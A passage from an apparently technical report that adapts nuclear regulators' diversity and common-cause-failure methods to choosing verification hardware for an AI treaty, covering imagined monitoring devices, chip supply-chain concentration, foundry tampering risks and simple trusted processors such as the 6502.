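The NRC uses these terms more narrowly than usual. Its "design diversity" refers mainly to differences in technology. It also splits what is usually called functional diversity into signal diversity (what the sensors measure) and functional diversity (what the equipment does).

In the ranking for equipment, one manufacturer with two fundamentally different designs ranks above two manufacturers that make the same design, so a second vendor does not guarantee diversity. Preckshot mentions that two suppliers may buy the same circuit boards from a third company and sell them under their own labels. A company new to the field may bring human diversity, but it may also make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid.

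Some design differences are nearly worthless in software. Relay engineers used to pair a circuit that acts when it receives power with one that acts when it loses power, but found that this helped less than they had hoped. A programmer can reproduce the same difference with a single instruction that swaps true and false.

Preckshot also suggests how to combine the attributes. An analogue system easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems that use different computers from different manufacturers count as diverse if their software also differs, or if both their functions and their signals differ. These rules apply only if the systems are independent. If one can disrupt the other, or both rely on the same input, the analyst has to assume that they fail together.

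### Scoring the differences

Power companies found the method hard to use because they could combine the attributes in a great many ways and nobody had said which combinations were enough. In their analyses, they typically concluded that human diversity was the attribute least likely to lead to a dispute with the regulator if they claimed it.

The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) attempts to settle how much diversity is enough. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied nine nuclear power stations outside the United States, along with practice in spaceflight, aviation, chemical plants and railways. They expanded the six attributes to seven by separating the equipment's manufacturer from its processing hardware. They also renamed "human" to "life-cycle" and "software" to "logic", a term that includes devices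 without conventional programs. The seven attributes contain 25 criteria.

From the survey they derived three baseline strategies. Each combines differences that designers introduce deliberately with others that follow from the choice of technology.

| Strategy | Example | Deliberate differences | Differences that follow from the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: different technologies | Digital and analogue | 7 | 11 |
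| B: different approaches within one technology | A general-purpose processor and a programmable logic chip | 9 | 8 |
| C: different architectures within one approach | Two makes of microprocessor | 12 | 2 |

The counts show why the NRC starts with technology. Designers who pair two microprocessors have to plan and check nearly twice as many differences as those who pair a digital system with an analogue one, yet they get fewer differences in total. All three strategies require different companies, functions and signals.

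The document also includes a worksheet for scoring a design against these baselines, with a weight for the effectiveness of each criterion and attribute. The researchers based the weights on the 1994 attributes, expert knowledge and their survey of existing practice rather than on measured failures, and they acknowledge that nobody could yet quantify the effect of diversity. A survey of designs that engineers built and regulators accepted cannot show how often the paired systems would have failed together, since a safety system may run for decades without facing the demand that would reveal a shared fault. To the extent that common use raised a criterion's weight, a high score means mainly that a design resembles existing ones.

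### The current rule

NRC staff now follow the ninth revision of the agency's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). It says the 2010 scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only justification for a design.

The NRC's policy on common-cause failures has become more flexible. Under a 1993 decision, a plant needed a diverse means of protection whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. In August 2022, Dorman (2022), the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* to accept risk-based arguments as well, which could include arguments for having no diverse automatic equipment at all. The commissioners approved a modified version with four points in May 2023.

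1. The applicant assesses the whole plant's defences against common failures of the digital system, in as much depth as the risk justifies.
2. The applicant analyses each possible common failure with realistic assumptions, a risk-based method, or both.
3. The applicant shows that the failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. If it adds significant risk and no other measure is adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.
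4. The control room has displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail with the digital system, or the applicant proposes something equally safe.

Diversity is therefore one option among several. An applicant can also rule out a common failure by testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device that reads only two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years, even without the sequences. In practice, only very simple devices can qualify this way.

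An applicant who relies on diversity within the digital system must show that each diverse part can perform the safety function alone. The parts may not depend on common components, or share power supplies, memory, communication modules or maintenance tools whose failure could defeat them all. Reviewers also consider systems that act when they should not. If part of an emergency cooling system starts by mistake and the displays wrongly show that all of it is running, operators may need longer to resolve the problem than if nothing had started.

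Revision 9 still seems to be in force, but it may not last. The NRC (2026) explained in an April notice that an executive order of May 2025 requires it to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting a newer engineering standard for safety systems (*Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*, 2025). In March 2026 it released drafts of the two-volume *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026).

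### Sizewell B

The main example of Strategy A in the NRC survey is Sizewell B in England, where the primary protection system runs on microprocessors and the secondary system is analogue. This difference in technology is the strongest form of design diversity, and it brings other kinds with it. The hard-wired backup shares no microprocessor or compiler with the primary system, and it has no software in which another programmer could repeat a mistake. A backup without software is very valuable because testing can support only modest claims for the primary system's software.

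Using different technologies adds much less diversity in the other attributes. If two such systems used the same pressure sensors, one bad calibration could give both wrong readings. If the same analysts calculated the shutdown limits for both, they could make the same mistake twice. Strategy A therefore still requires different companies, functions and signals. Sizewell B's primary system also has functionally diverse subsystems, so the plant does not rely on the backup for all its diversity.

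A regulator still cannot multiply the failure rates of a digital system and an analogue one to estimate how often both will fail, because both may be weak on the same demands. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) calculates how bad this could be for an unnamed reactor with software in one protection channel and only hardware in the other. Engineers had already estimated how often the hardware would fail on each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but for the software they had only an overall failure rate. The paper therefore assumes the worst case, in which the software's failures all occur on the types of demand that the hardware handles least well.

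Suppose the software fails once in 1,000 demands. The hardware channel fails once in 10,000 on most demands, but once in 100 on a difficult type that makes up 1% of all demands. Its average failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, so multiplying the two rates would suggest that both fail together about once in 5 million demands. In the worst case, all the software's failures are on the difficult type, and both fail together once in 100,000 demands, 50 times as often.

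This calculation can be done without knowing which demands the software is likely to fail on. It assumes that the two channels fail independently within each type of demand, which is easier to defend when every demand of that type needs the same equipment to work. A treaty body could use the same approach to pair a complex monitor with a simple one. It would measure how often the simple monitor misses each kind of violation, then assume that all of the complex monitor's misses involve the kind the simple one misses most often.

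### Two imagined monitoring devices

The six attributes can also be applied to treaty equipment. The devices and verdicts in this example are invented.

Companies in two rival countries each build a device that looks for undeclared training in an AI data centre's network traffic. The devices have different processor designs, operating systems and analysis programs, but the same foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) made both processors. Both devices also sign their reports with the same cryptographic library and receive their copy of the traffic from the same tap point.

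| Attribute | What differs | What the devices share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Internal architecture | Digital technology and general approach | Slightly different |
| Equipment | Manufacturer and processor design | The foundry | Different apart from the foundry |
| Functional | Nothing important | Both look for training in network traffic | Not different |
| Human | Companies, managers and engineers | The foundry's staff and the library's authors | Mostly different |
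| Signal | Nothing | Traffic from one tap point | Not different |
| Software | Operating systems and analysis programs | The library that signs reports | Partly different |

The two devices are not independent, because neither will see traffic that the data centre's owner routes around the tap point. An analyst would therefore have to assume that they fail together. A buyer who asked only about nationality, manufacturer and code would still be fairly satisfied, and under Preckshot's rule for combining attributes, two digital systems with different computers, manufacturers and software could even count as diverse. But the pair would fail the NRC's 2024 criteria, because both devices need the same component to work. It also has none of the signal differences in the 2010 strategies.

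A fault in the shared library could be harder to notice than a broken tap. If it let somebody forge signatures, both devices could appear to be sending genuine reports. A crash would be easier to notice because both devices would stop reporting and inspectors would investigate.

The shared foundry is the hardest item to judge. The two processors have different designs, so a mistake in one need not appear in the other, but a manufacturing defect or deliberate tampering could affect both. Preckshot warns that different computers may contain the same chips, but none of the 25 criteria from 2010 covers different chips made in the same foundry.

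Adding a third traffic monitor from a third country would not help if it used the same tap point. Changing one of the two existing devices to measure power draw would help more, because that device would use a different signal and no longer depend on the tap. Giving one device a different cryptographic library would be a sensible and probably cheap next step.

### Using the method without failure data

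The method's main strength is that the NRC's questions make a reviewer find out what the devices share, which in this example would reveal the tap point. The problem with scoring is that it gives credit for each difference, even though one shared part can cancel many of them. If these two companies also adopted different programming languages and test teams, their score could rise while both devices still missed the same traffic. A treaty body should therefore insist that any shared part that could defeat both devices is dealt with before it compares scores.

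Measured failures are only a rough check on the rankings. Preckshot ranked programming language last among the software differences because modern languages have become so similar. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests of AI-written programs, changing the language helped less than changing the model. This fits Preckshot's ranking, although the older rankings do not cover the choice of model.

The method also deals mainly with accidents. The 2024 guidance covers hidden design defects, and NRC staff review a system's cybersecurity features only to check that they do not interfere with safety. Reactor engineers work from a list of possible events. A state that wanted to cheat would look for something missing from that list, or corrupt a supplier.

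The analyst assumes the most harmful credible outputs, and this part of the method would still work well against an opponent because the result does not depend on how rarely a fault would cause trouble by chance. A treaty body could list the violations it worries about and suppose, for each shared part, that every device containing it reports nothing wrong. It would then check whether another layer could still detect the violation. For the imagined pair, losing the tap point would leave inspectors dependent on power sensors, informants or intelligence.

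Regulators have practical reasons for relying on judgement. Preckshot argues that nobody could list every possible software error in a reasonable time, so an analysis can't wait for a complete list. The NRC concluded in 2010 that the qualitative evidence clearly showed a benefit from diversity, though nobody could quantify it. The Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that an international working group found universal recognition of the need for diversity and defence in depth. This suggests that regulators in different countries share the same opinion, though they may have learned it from each other. Bishop describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, and on that view missing data is a reason to use more diversity.

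In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a study for the British nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain why better data may not become available. There are too many combinations of possible differences between versions to test them all. An experiment would need many versions of one program, which would be expensive, and its result might not apply to the next product. A measure meant to increase diversity could also reduce it, although they think it reasonable to assume that this does not happen until somebody finds a case where it does.

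They advise separating the development teams first, then adding any difference that is cheap, plausibly useful and free of obvious side effects. For more expensive choices, they offer two criteria, which can conflict. Developers can concentrate diversity on the activities most likely to produce common failures, or they can vary the whole process as completely as possible, because in high-quality work they may not be able to tell where the remaining danger is.

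## How many separate suppliers and nations are available

The market limits which kinds of diversity a treaty body can buy. In the imagined pair of network monitors, two companies from rival countries designed their own processors but had them made at the same foundry. Real buyers of advanced chips would often have the same problem, because only a few companies design the chips used in the many brands of AI hardware, and most of those companies depend on one manufacturer.

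### From brands to factories

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, covers five designers of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. Four are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one is Chinese (Huawei). The five together account for most of the world's AI computing power. Most of the sales estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, so the number of designers is more reliable than any designer's exact share.

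The four American designers all depend on TSMC, a foundry based in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, TSMC makes the logic wafers that do the calculations and does the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory. Three other companies make that memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Estimates of TSMC's market share depend on how the analyst defines the market. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of the "pure-foundry" market at 75%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives 72.5% for the previous quarter. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects only 44% for 2026, because IDC's broader market includes companies that manufacture their own designs. For the advanced processes used in current AI accelerators, Epoch AI estimates about 90%. The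 memory figures below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). DRAM is a type of memory chip, and HBM is one kind of DRAM.

| What the share measures | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Foundry revenue, all processes, third quarter of 2026 | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5%, UMC 4%, GlobalFoundries 3% |
| Manufacturing with advanced processes | TSMC about 90% |
| HBM sales, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% |
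| All DRAM sales, second quarter of 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 25%, Micron 24%, CXMT 10% |

With these shares, a buyer would get little diversity by chance. Two chips picked at random, with odds proportional to foundry revenue, would come from the same foundry about 57% of the time. For chips made with the advanced processes, the figure would be at least 81%. Two random purchases of HBM would come from the same maker a little under 40% of the time.

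Buyers looking for a second advanced chip manufacturer have some choice. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung brought chips made with 2-nanometre processes to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. However, those chips were processors for laptops and phones. Moving an accelerator from TSMC to either company would take a substantial redesign, because each foundry has its own rules for laying out circuits.

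A second factory would still use the same lithography supplier. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all order from ASML, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says makers of both advanced logic and DRAM chips are adopting its EUV machines. ASML gets its optics from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, according to longform.social's commentary on ASML's annual report.

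Chips from different companies may also be designed with the same software, which manufacturing figures do not show. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of the software used to design advanced chips. All three are based in the United States, although Siemens EDA belongs to a German group. The American government could therefore restrict their sales to China, as it did for several weeks in 2025. A fault in a design tool could affect chips from several companies, much as a compiler can introduce the same error into different programs.

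Processor designs offer somewhat more choice. Most server processors use either the x86 instruction set, used by Intel and AMD, or one from the British company Arm. Nvidia's Grace and Huawei's Kunpeng processors both use Arm's, but their circuits and faults can be quite different because an instruction set defines only the commands a processor must execute. RISC-V is a free instruction set, so a treaty body could commission a processor that uses it without a licence from any company.

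Most computer makers buy firmware from the three suppliers behind the logo flaws, two American and one Taiwanese. Many products use the open-source cryptography library OpenSSL. Tongsuo, a Chinese library that supports China's national algorithms, began as a copy of OpenSSL, so an American device that used OpenSSL and a Chinese one that used Tongsuo could share a good deal of code. GmSSL, another Chinese library, would be a better choice because its developers rewrote it from scratch for version 3.

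### Two brands from one factory

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors run the same computation on devices from several suppliers. Inspectors could use Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350 accelerators, which have different designers, circuits and software. But TSMC makes the logic for both, using a 4-nanometre process for Nvidia's and a 3-nanometre process for AMD's, and packages both with their memory. ASML supplies the EUV machines used to make both.

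Comparing the two results could still expose a backdoor that Nvidia or AMD had put into its own design. It would be weaker evidence against tampering at TSMC, although an attacker there would have to understand both designs and make the two chips give the same wrong answer. Dependence on ASML is less worrying because a lithography machine copies patterns that the chipmaker supplies, so it is hard to see how it could add matching hidden circuits to two different chips. Relying on ASML is mainly a risk to supply, whereas a shared foundry or design tool can plausibly cause joint failures. Market shares therefore don't measure the probability that two chips fail together.

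Having several countries in the supply chain provides redundancy only if each can supply a complete alternative. An accelerator might combine American design, Taiwanese manufacturing and Korean memory, and rely on Dutch machines that contain German optics. Every chip then depends on all five countries. If each of five stages had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, 4.9% of designs would have at least one.

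### How separate China's chain is

China comes closest to having a complete alternative. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, and the Shanghai foundry SMIC makes chips for Huawei. *Chipmakers are earning more and more*, from hi-tech.ua, describes SMIC as busy with Huawei's orders for phone processors and AI servers. SMIC's revenue reached another record in the third quarter of 2026, which Counterpoint Research attributes to strong local demand and orders moving from overseas. SMIC's 5% share covers everything it makes, so it does not measure China's share of AI chips.

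This supply chain still shares several suppliers with the other one. Analysts who opened Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators in 2025 found logic chips made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that about 38% of the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 did not go into the four American designers' chips. Epoch AI considers this consistent with reports that Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before new export controls. A Huawei accelerator and an Nvidia one could therefore have contained logic from the same foundry and memory from the same company.

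China's domestic memory industry is growing quickly. Counterpoint Research estimates that CXMT, a Chinese maker, had 10% of DRAM sales in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier. The figure is uncertain, because an earlier Counterpoint estimate for the same quarter, reported by TweakTown, was 7%. CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM table. Huawei said in 2025 that it would use its own HBM in accelerators planned for 2026.

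The chains overlap most in manufacturing tools. China bought 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025, down from 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC makes its most advanced chips with older machines and has to expose the finest layers several times, which costs more and tends to spoil more chips. In December 2025, press reports described a Chinese EUV prototype that had not yet produced working chips. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped build it by copying ASML's approach, so even a domestic machine might not be a fully separate design.

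| Stage | Nvidia and AMD | Huawei | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | The two companies | Huawei | Little that outsiders know of |
| Logic | TSMC | SMIC, and TSMC in some earlier chips | Less as old stocks run out |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Korean stockpiles and early domestic products | Less as China's output grows |
| Lithography | ASML's EUV machines | ASML's older machines | The supplier, but not the most advanced machines |
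| Design software | Mostly American tools | American and Chinese tools | Some tools |

American export controls are making the two supply chains more separate. The US government introduced them to slow China's progress, but if they continue, they may also give a future treaty body two sources of hardware that are more distinct from each other.

### Whether a second nation adds different faults

Suppliers that answer to rival governments may still share faults. If an American and a Chinese device both contained code from OpenSSL, one bug could defeat both without either government having infiltrated the other's supplier. Conversely, one intelligence agency could compromise devices from two American companies even if the devices' faults were unrelated. A buyer needs to examine both risks, and the history of Crypto AG is a warning against judging either by a supplier's nationality.

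A truly separate supply chain might also be less mature. Suppose two devices from the established chain each have a 2% chance of containing a flaw that hides violations, and half of that risk comes from a part they share. Both would be flawed about 1% of the time. If one is replaced with a device from a separate chain that has a 10% chance of such a flaw, and the two risks are independent, both would be flawed only 0.2% of the time. The pair would be less likely to hide a violation even though the new device is more likely to be flawed, but the new device would probably also cause more false alarms and repairs.

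This calculation leaves out the parties' distrust of each other. If the data centre is in China, American inspectors would give little weight to a clean report from a device China built, so with two national chains they may have only one device they trust. To have two, they would need another device from a chain China does not control, and that device would quite possibly also contain TSMC chips.

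Inspecting the other side's device could rebuild some of this trust, but a separate supply chain may be closed to outsiders. Huawei did not announce who made the processor in its 2023 Mate 60 phone, so analysts had to cut the chip open to find out. Chinese inspectors might find American companies equally unwilling to reveal their designs. A closed product may also have fewer published flaws only because fewer people have been able to test it.

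### Processors from the 1970s

Verification equipment does not have to use the most advanced chips. Nuclear researchers have taken this idea furthest. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype inspection system built around the 6502, a processor from 1975.

An information barrier measures a warhead's radiation to confirm that the warhead is genuine without showing inspectors the secret measurements. The host fears that the device will leak those secrets, while the inspectors fear a hidden switch that would make it accept a fake. Hosts and inspectors of an AI data centre would have much the same fears about a monitoring device. After almost 30 years of research on information barriers, no system had gained wide acceptance, partly because builders found it difficult to prove that their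 electronics contained no hidden switches or side channels.

Kütt and Glaser argue that the 6502 processor is very unlikely to contain a backdoor for sensitive measurements of this kind, because nobody expected it to be used for them when it was designed. The processor is also extremely simple, with about 4,200 transistors compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Its 8-micron features are more than ten times the wavelength of visible light, so inspectors can examine them with an ordinary microscope. Enthusiasts have already photographed a 6502 and reconstructed its circuit.

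Their prototype uses the architecture of the Apple II home computer, with purpose-built boards to record gamma rays. It shows that a processor this old can handle an inspection measurement, but it doesn't show that two rival governments would accept the result. Besides the processor, inspectors would still have to trust the memory, the power supply and the circuits that turn the detector's signal into numbers.

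Somebody could also make a counterfeit 6502 today with extra circuits inside. Opening a random sample of the chips would be a good defence, because each one has so little in it to check. The processor's long use also helps, because programmers have known its main bugs for decades, including one that makes a jump instruction read part of its destination from the wrong place.

Supplying AI data centres would be much harder than supplying a few warhead inspections. If one power sensor covered a server with eight accelerators, the four million chips in Baker and colleagues' cost estimate would need 500,000 sensors. Old stocks of processors would be a poor source for that many. A treaty body could commission new chips from the old design, which would be just as simple, but their makers would know what they were for, so most of the historical argument for trusting them would be lost.

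### How old a monitoring chip can be

The right age for a processor depends on its job. The original 6502 runs at about one million clock cycles a second. If a sensor took 100 power readings a second, the processor would have 10,000 cycles for each, enough to smooth the readings and compare them with a limit. A fast network link might carry 400 gigabits, or 50 billion bytes, every second. Even if the 6502 could process one byte per cycle, it would be 50,000 times too slow. A network tap needs much newer electronics, though not necessarily the most advanced.

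Between these extremes, buyers have more choice than they do for accelerators. The ten largest foundries in TrendForce's ranking are based in Taiwan, South Korea, China, the United States and Israel, and most of them specialise in older processes. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon compete with ASML to supply lithography machines for these processes. Some foundries, including SkyWater in the United States and IHP in Germany, have published the technical data for 130-nanometre processes, so engineers can design chips for them with open-source software. Two rival states could each repeat the steps from source code to finished layout and check that their results match.

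Manufacturing capacity is the main practical problem. TrendForce reports that supply for some older chipmaking processes tightened in 2026 and that prices may rise further. But an order for monitoring devices would be tiny compared with demand from makers of televisions and laptops.

Since 2025, several proposals have applied similar reasoning to AI, though none depends on a processor as old as the 6502. The taps and sensors proposed by Baker and colleagues do not need to be as fast as an accelerator, so engineers can optimise them for security. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose hardware in data centres, and Cankaya and colleagues a gateway.

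| Device | Why both sides might trust it | What may still need advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead monitor with a 6502 | It is simple, and its processor is older than its task | Nothing |
| Attached taps and sensors | Both sides vet the designs | A trusted cluster that re-runs samples of declared work |
| Narrow-purpose hardware in data centres | It does little, so there is less to inspect | The neutral data centre |
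| Gateway on external links | No processor needs the trust of both sides | The secure facility that checks selected records |

In all three AI proposals, the attached device can be simple, but somebody still has to check the data it collects. A treaty body could use older accelerators for this if it checks only a small sample. Re-running one job in 1,000 from a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would take the equivalent of 100 of them. If the older, trusted chips were a fiftieth as fast, 5,000 would be enough. However, different types of chip can round numbers differently, so a re-run might not match the original exactly even if nobody cheated. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within that allowance.

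### Checks built into the accelerator

The on-chip layer has to come from the advanced supply chain, because its security features are part of the accelerator. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop simple, open-source security circuits that both sides have vetted, and chip designers to include them in leading AI chips. The designs of these circuits would be easier to trust, but the circuits would still share a chip with billions of other transistors, some of which might bypass them. For American designs, TSMC would probably make the whole chip. Baker and colleagues also list checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design as an unsolved problem.

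A separate security chip made with an older process would be easier to inspect. It could protect the keys used to sign reports, but it would have to rely on the accelerator for information about the accelerator's own activity. Inspectors would then know that nobody had altered a report after the accelerator produced it, but not whether the report was true.

The other two hardware layers can only partly avoid the problem. The strongest network taps would need cooperation from the companies that make the machines around the accelerator. Power sensors can be completely separate, but the cluster that re-runs declared work may not be.

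Attestations from both Nvidia and AMD accelerators could protect a treaty body against a fault in one company's design. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, so it would be safer to follow the NRC's method and assume that tampering at the foundry would make both attestations fail together. A sensor with an older chip from another foundry would add more protection against such tampering than a third brand of accelerator made by TSMC.
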